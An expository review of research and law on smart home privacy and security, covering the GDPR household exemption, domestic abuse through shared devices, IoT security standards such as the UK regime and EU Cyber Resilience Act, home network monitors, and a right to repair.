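De Conca (2020) argues in *Between a rock and a hard place* that the owner of a smart speaker should not normally be a data controller for guests' data. A speaker listens for a wake word and then sends what it hears to the company's servers until it has finished the task. If the owner asks for a song while a guest is talking, the recording may include the guest. The owner's only real control is the mute button. The owner did not choose what the speaker records or how long the company keeps it, and does not want the guest's conversation.

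She also argues that data protection should work like product liability law, under which a guest injured by a faulty appliance cannot sue the host merely for having bought it. She quotes the Advocate General in *Fashion ID*: "Making everyone responsible means that no-one will in fact be responsible." A guest would gain little from a claim against a host who cannot produce the data, while the company could shift the blame to the host.

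This is persuasive for accidental recordings, but less so where the owner can access them. De Conca herself reports that Google Home kept voices it did not recognise in a separate log, which the owner could open and delete. She accepts that the household exemption would probably not apply if sensors reached the street or a neighbour's flat, though she thinks the owner should still not count as a controller in most such cases. She is unsure about people who work in the home, such as cleaners.

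De Conca's argument would not protect John, who sought out the data, because her appliance comparison assumes that the host has not misused the product. Her position is therefore closer to that of Urquhart's group than it first appears, and both worry about burdening ordinary owners. For serious harm between individuals, she would rely on civil and criminal law. *Fairhurst v Woodard* gives this approach some support, because the claimant won on harassment as well as data protection.

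Van de Sloot is less willing to leave the exemption as it is. He finds that its drafters never settled what it was for, and that regulators have been more lenient than the court. The European Data Protection Board accepts that a tourist may film a holiday for friends and family. Dutch guidance went further and treated a body camera worn in the street as household use if the wearer kept the footage private. This is hard to reconcile with *Ryneš*.

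He considers abolishing the exemption, with relief for people who process small amounts of data that is not sensitive. One reason is that people can now do serious harm without publishing anything. His example is a man who makes a sexual deepfake of his former girlfriend and keeps it on his computer, where the GDPR does not apply. But regulators lack the staff to police private homes, and he fears that trying to do so could cause more harm than it prevents.

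Another option, which Van de Sloot tentatively calls the most elegant, is to exempt data that somebody processes in a private sphere and keeps there. This would exempt diaries and family photographs, but it might also exempt John, who watches alone in his flat and shows nobody what he sees. A narrower exemption, covering only data from the person's own private sphere, would leave John subject to the GDPR. Van de Sloot rejects it because the GDPR would then also apply to an ordinary diary about other people. No simple boundary seems to separate the diary from the surveillance, which is a reason to consider what the person does with the data, as Chen and colleagues suggest.

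### Sharing a home, and watching someone in it

*The cardboard box study* (Kilic, Crabtree and colleagues, 2021) offers evidence on how often people who live together want this kind of protection. The researchers visited 22 British households in late 2018, using a cardboard box in place of Databox, which was not ready. In sessions lasting from 50 minutes to two hours, 38 participants sorted cards representing different kinds of household data and discussed who should manage the data and who should see it.

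Privacy was not a constant concern for people who lived together. They already knew a great deal about each other and shared much of their data by default. When they wanted privacy, it was mostly to keep someone safe or protect their standing with others. They negotiated access as the need arose, which fitted poorly with software that relies on each person setting formal rules. The study is a useful warning against requiring formal consent for devices that couples share, such as thermostats. Goulden worked on both this study and *Domesticating Data*, so the study is better read as a correction to the idea of privacy as individual control than as an attack on Urquhart's position.

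The study by Kilic and colleagues provides little evidence about coercive relationships. They recruited people through their own social networks, and participants from the same household took part together. Someone who was afraid of a partner would have had good reason to keep quiet. The researchers also write that the GDPR leaves household members free to process each other's data as they wish. That claim is too broad after the ruling in *Ryneš*, and the household exemption never covers the company that supplies the device.

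Other studies that Urquhart and Chen review found more unequal homes. Christine Geeng and Franziska Roesner found that one person, usually a man, tends to bring in the devices and manage them for everyone else. Eric Zeng and colleagues described residents who did not have the app or could not change the settings, and a husband who used a smart lock to monitor comings and goings. Diana Freed and colleagues found that people who abuse their partners often track and threaten them through functions the abuser is authorised to use, so better protection against hackers would not stop the abuse.

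Another story by Flintham and colleagues shows how this could work in a home. Leslie never registers Sam, a new partner, as a full user. The shower runs cold, the washing machine ruins Sam's clothes, and Leslie insists that Sam is imagining things. Sam eventually proves residence with utility bills and government records and obtains an audit from the smart home company, which reveals everything Leslie has done. The audit is a better remedy than Mary's access request because it shows who gave each command. But an abuser who can prove residence could use the same log to track a victim's movements.

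Giving everyone equal power would create other problems. In one story, a company responds to a court ruling by requiring every family member's consent before any device can operate. A boy then gets himself and his sister out of a morning of school by refusing the front door lock's terms. Flintham and colleagues prefer systems that families can arrange for themselves, though in a coercive home the abuser may be the one who arranges them.

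More modest changes look safer. Freed and colleagues suggest hiding a person's recent location by default. Zeng and colleagues want separate accounts and visible signs when a device is recording. Geeng and Roesner want physical switches for basic functions and a way to delete or move data when somebody leaves. Mary would also need the company to end John's access once she showed that he no longer lived there. Utility bills would be poor evidence, because John may still be paying them.

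## Who should keep smart home devices secure?

Even if the company ends John's access, a stranger might get into the doorbell camera that Mary has pointed at the street. The manufacturer designed the camera's login and decides how long to provide updates. But Mary is probably a data controller because the camera films a public place, and the GDPR requires controllers to keep personal data secure. Urquhart and Jiahong Chen have studied why companies sell insecure devices and what the law can reasonably expect of a household, and they want companies to do most of the work of keeping devices secure.

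### Why companies sell insecure devices

Chen and Urquhart interviewed 13 experts between August and December 2019, for 25 to 60 minutes each. Five worked in civil society, four in industry, three in government and one in legal services. All had worked in or with an organisation that made IoT products or provided IoT services. The researchers found the first interviewees through gatekeepers and their own professional contacts, then found others through those interviewees (snowball sampling). One researcher labelled the themes in seven transcripts and the other in six. They merged their labels, went through the transcripts again and checked each other's work, so that neither person's reading would dominate.

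The technical problems were mostly familiar. Niaj, a policy director (all the names are pseudonyms), blamed both low-powered devices without a proper interface and bad habits such as default passwords. Bob, a technology programme manager, worried about giving people too many warnings, and Heidi, a chief technology officer, added that some would be false alarms. Judy, a technical lead, pointed out that an attacker who took over an elderly person's heating could kill them if they were unable to adjust it.

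The law did not help much at the time. Erin, a government researcher, described "an absolute mountain of competing sets of guidance", which a start-up might not have time to work through. Ivan, a lawyer, said a company could sell an insecure product and nobody would notice for a year or two, until it turned up in a botnet (a network of devices that attackers control remotely). Mike, who ran a legal services firm, did not expect customers to enforce security law themselves because "most people hate lawyers".

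The study found organisational barriers to keeping devices secure. Alice, a policy adviser, said engineers find it hard to persuade managers to delay a product because of a risk that may not appear for five or ten years. Bob said that legal and technical staff often did not understand each other. Mallory, another chief technology officer, thought the main expense was supporting a product throughout its life, not making it. A company that needs to sell its first device quickly has little reason to budget for years of support.

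Thirteen interviews can show how these pressures work, but not how many companies give in to them. The researchers found interviewees partly through their own network, and only four came from industry. A manager who had knowingly released an insecure product might also have given different reasons. The findings agree with what Urquhart heard in 2016 about small firms putting off security, although both samples were made up of experts, not ordinary customers.

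### What "secure by design" left out

In 2018, the UK government published *Secure by Design*, a report that aimed to move the burden of security from consumers to manufacturers. A voluntary code of practice followed, with 13 guidelines on matters such as default passwords, software updates and the deletion of personal data. Chen and Urquhart mainly criticise the guidelines for dealing with the product and neglecting the company behind it. The GDPR, by contrast, requires "technical and organisational measures". Chen and Urquhart want policymakers to consider who makes decisions inside a company, and whether security staff have any influence before the design is finished.

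This criticism of the code's wording is fair, but it understates what the guidelines would require in practice. A company needs people to write the updates it promises and read the vulnerability reports it invites. A regulator can also test a doorbell for a default password much more easily than it can test whether lawyers and engineers talk to each other. Chen and Urquhart recommend stronger leadership and closer cooperation between departments, but do not explain what legal rule would produce them.

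Their other recommendations are more practical. They want vendors to support devices for as long as they are in use, including through updates, technical help and secure removal of data at the end. They also suggest certification by an approved body, which would turn overlapping standards into one set of requirements that a small company could follow. The best-known international scheme, Common Criteria, is poorly suited to smart homes because it is slow and expensive. It also certifies a particular version of a product, which fits poorly with regular security updates.

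Labels are a cheaper option. In 2019 the government preferred a compulsory security label, but the next year it chose to make the top three guidelines mandatory instead. The interviewees disagreed about labels too. Grace, a cybersecurity professional, compared them to the nutritional information on food, while Mike replied that shoppers should not have to check whether supermarket food is fit to eat.

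Chen and Urquhart combine the two positions. The law bans unsafe food but only requires information about unhealthy food, so it could ban devices that fail the top three guidelines and label the rest according to how well they meet the other ten. This is probably their best proposal, because shoppers would not have to work out whether a default password was dangerous. It is less clear that the labels would change what people buy. In their chapter on accountability, Urquhart and Chen cite a study by Pardis Emami-Naeini and colleagues in which people valued security and privacy less than price and features. Participants said they might pay 10 to 30 per cent more for a device that came with security and privacy information, but they may not pay that much when they actually buy one.

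### What Article 32 would ask of Mary

Article 32 of the GDPR requires a data controller to take security measures that suit the risk, considering the available technology, the cost and the nature of the processing. A company might encrypt its data, test its defences regularly and make sure it can restore lost files. Mary could probably just choose a strong password, install updates, delete old recordings and keep her login to herself. If an intruder copied her footage, she might have to notify the regulator within 72 hours. She would normally also have to tell the people filmed if the risk to them was high, although she might not know who they were.

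Mary would also have to show that she had complied. Companies do this with audits, written policies, staff training and data protection officers. Urquhart and Chen ask whether anyone would really audit a spouse's password or review the family's plan for a data breach. Households usually lack the necessary skills, and their members have not agreed to manage one another like employees.

Research on how people live with technology gives further reasons for doubt. Michelle Mazurek and colleagues found that people's decisions about sharing files at home depended partly on who was present, where they were and the time of day. A company's fixed list of permissions would not capture this. Timo Jakobi and colleagues found that people wanted detailed information about a new smart home system, but later wanted information only when it was not working or needed attention. People with a duty of continuous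 oversight would have to stay interested for longer than they naturally do.

Hue Watson and colleagues found that a group sharing accounts and devices is only as secure as its most careless member, which can cause resentment. They suggest letting more knowledgeable people manage security for the others. That might work well for an elderly parent, but it would also let someone like John justify holding all the passwords.

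Urquhart and Chen conclude that vendors should build security tools that ordinary people can use, and be able to show that they have done so. The householder could then cite the tool as evidence of compliance. This division of labour is sensible and Article 32 is flexible enough to permit it, but regulators have not yet said whether they would accept such evidence. Horizon's *UK Parliament POSTnote* reports that Parliament's 2020 briefing on edge computing questioned whether everyone with responsibilities under data protection law was equipped to meet them. The briefing cited Chen and colleagues' article on domestic responsibility.

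### Can a monitor protect the home?

The DADA project, on which Urquhart was a co-investigator, tried to build such a tool. According to the Centre for Data, Culture & Society's *Defence Against the Dark Artefacts (DADA)*, a smart appliance can become a "dark artefact" when it fails or stops receiving updates and exposes its owner to hackers. In the slide presentation *Defence Against the Dark Artefacts*, McAuley (2018) explained that better products would not be enough because new security measures would not fix the devices already in people's homes, companies limit how long they provide updates, attackers keep finding new methods, and the public will never become network security experts.

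DADA can compare what a device does on the home network with its Manufacturer Usage Description (MUD), a formal description of the connections the device needs for its intended purpose. A thermostat, for example, might need to contact only its manufacturer's server. If it started sending traffic to thousands of unfamiliar addresses, DADA would detect this, alert the householder and offer options such as blocking the thermostat from the network.

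Other tools divide the work differently. The prototype IoT Sentinel identifies vulnerable devices and can isolate them automatically. Another prototype, HomeSnitch, translates network traffic into descriptions such as "sending video to a remote user". Aretha combines training with a firewall that people control in plain language. Users still had trouble judging which internet addresses were safe to block, so its researchers suggested that experts prepare lists for them to adjust. Placing the device visibly in the living room also had an unexpected benefit, because it started conversations about privacy among people who had previously left the subject to one person.

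A monitor can contain a faulty device but cannot repair it, and blocking the thermostat may cut off the app that controls the heating. A monitor is also bad at detecting misuse that looks normal. The traffic may match the device's profile even when a company collects too much data through its usual server, or when John watches the doorbell camera using a valid password. Whoever runs the monitor may also learn a lot about what everyone else in the house is doing.

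### The danger inside the house

Standards for device security have a similar weakness. Piasecki, Urquhart and McAuley (2021), in *Defence against the dark artefacts*, examined the 13 principles in the UK code and the European standard EN 303 645. They identified two assumptions: that devices will continue to rely on the cloud, and that the home is a safe place run by a well-meaning person.

They use routine activity theory, from criminology, to test what the standards could prevent. According to the theory, a crime requires a motivated offender, a suitable target and the absence of a capable guardian. One of their examples is Hello Barbie, a talking doll from 2015 that sent recordings of children over the internet for processing. The security researcher Matt Jakubowski gained access to its account information, audio files and microphone. The doll's online service allowed weak passwords and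 unlimited guesses, so better password rules might have acted as a guardian. Databox, the home data store, could also have helped by keeping the recordings in the house.

Their other main example is Mirai, a botnet that flooded websites with traffic in 2016. It did this by taking over cameras and routers that had default or weak passwords. Piasecki and colleagues admit that Databox would have struggled to stop it without better password protection. This weakens their argument about the cloud, since many of the most important precautions are the same wherever a company stores the data. They also reason from past incidents rather than testing Databox against an actual attack.

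They are more convincing about the home. They compared the 13 principles with a list of known threats and found that none dealt with human threats from inside the household. They cite a 2018 *New York Times* report about domestic abuse in which one woman found that the code for her front door changed every day, and another person kept hearing the doorbell when nobody was there. A strong password chosen by the abuser might even have made it harder for the victims to regain control.

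Piasecki and colleagues accept that Databox would probably not help here, because it governs data leaving the home, not how residents use devices against each other. They suggest that standards could remove features that make abuse easier, but leave the details to further research. One possibility is a button inside the house that disconnects all remote users. This would help Mary, since John has moved out, but it would not help someone who still lives with an abuser.

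### What the law now requires

Britain has made part of the voluntary code compulsory. *Cyber security of consumer IoT*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes the British regime as the world's first legislation on the security of consumer connectable products. The regime took effect on 29 April 2024 and covers manufacturers, importers and distributors. The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) enforces it, according to its guidance, *Consumer connectable product security regulations* (2024). The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes further but takes effect later.

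| | UK regime | EU Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 29 April 2024 | Reporting duties from 11 September 2026; main duties from 11 December 2027 |
| Passwords | No universal default passwords | Secure settings by default |
| Vulnerabilities | Manufacturer must provide a way to report them | Manufacturer must also fix them and report those that attackers are exploiting |
| Updates | Manufacturer must state how long they will last | Updates for the expected period of use, normally at least five years |

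The three British requirements listed in Electrical Review's *How to set security standards for IoT devices* look like the ban that Chen and Urquhart wanted, but the third is weaker than the code it draws on. The code told companies to keep software updated, whereas the law mainly makes them say how long they will do so. A manufacturer can therefore offer a short period of support as long as it is honest about it. There is also no compulsory label for the other ten guidelines, and no general rule about how a company organises its security work.

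The regime's coverage also has gaps. Global Compliance News' *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022* (2025) lists used products among the exclusions, along with laptops, tablets, smart meters and medical devices. Some exclusions make sense if other rules apply, but excluding used products matters to people who cannot afford new ones.

The Cyber Resilience Act comes closer to Chen and Urquhart's recommendations. Manufacturers must assess security risks, document their decisions and maintain a process for handling vulnerabilities, so the law regulates some of their internal processes. They must also tell buyers when support will end. Smart locks, security cameras and baby monitors are among the "important" products that face stricter checks, and an outside body must assess them if the manufacturer has not fully applied recognised standards. The scheme is closer to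 certification than to a label that helps shoppers compare secure products.

Campaigners had sought the five-year rule, among other changes, according to Privacy International's *Our position on the EU Cyber Resilience Act (CRA)*. Five years is normally the minimum, and the period can be shorter only if people are likely to use the product for less time than that. Manufacturers must consider how long people can reasonably expect to use the product, so a thermostat that should last ten years ought to receive updates for more than five, although regulators may have to argue with manufacturers about what is reasonable.

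As of December 2026, most of this protection is still a year away. Products that reach the market before 11 December 2027 will generally be exempt from the main duties unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them later, though the reporting duties already cover them. Until then, many wireless devices are covered by EU rules for radio equipment, which have included security requirements since August 2025. InterTradeIreland's *Understanding the UK Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act*, which the organisation reviewed in March 2026, raises the possibility that Britain will eventually move closer to the EU model, and of mutual recognition between the two.

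### When the updates stop

The day after support ends, Mary's doorbell will probably work as before. If somebody later discovers a new flaw and the manufacturer does not fix it, Mary can keep using the doorbell and accept the risk, disconnect it and lose the camera, or buy another one. If the manufacturer also shuts down the server, the features that depend on it will stop working even though nothing in the doorbell has broken.

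A right to repair could give her another choice. Boniface, Urquhart and Terras (2024), in *Towards a right to repair for the Internet of Things*, define it as the freedom to fix a device or have fair access to someone who can. They review the law and the academic literature, and treat hardware, software and data as connected parts of the problem. They find that supporters of repair are divided between those who want to protect the environment and those who want consumers to have more control. The two groups may want different laws, because a manufacturer could reduce waste by repairing every doorbell itself without giving Mary any more control over hers.

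Physical faults and cost still matter. Euroconsumers' *Software obsolescence as a business model* (2025) cites a 2020 survey in which 38 per cent of EU citizens who had replaced a digital device did so because the old one broke, and 30 per cent because it had serious performance problems. Only 14 per cent wanted new features. These figures cover digital devices generally, so they do not show how often people replace smart home products because support has ended. They suggest that many people would keep a device longer if it kept working properly.

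The effects will be unequal. Design Informatics' *Fixing the Future*, which describes the research project behind the repair article, warns of a digital divide between households that can replace redundant devices and those that cannot. Privacy International's *Best Before date policy brief* says out-of-date devices could be "tools of exclusion". The UK rules could make this worse, because someone who buys a used camera gets only what remains of its support period and may never see the original notice.

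The EU's newer repair rules offer little help with a doorbell. Since July 2026, manufacturers have had to repair certain products even after the legal guarantee expires. The list consists mainly of goods such as washing machines, fridges, televisions and phones, and does not include doorbells, smart speakers or thermostats.

Repair and security also conflict. A well-designed device accepts only software that carries the manufacturer's digital signature, which stops an attacker from installing a harmful version. After support ends, the same protection can stop a repair shop from installing a safe one. A manufacturer could hand over the means to approve updates when it stops writing them, but somebody would have to decide whom to trust with it. Otherwise, Mary couldn't replace doorbell software that lets a stranger see through the camera, even though she could replace a broken button.
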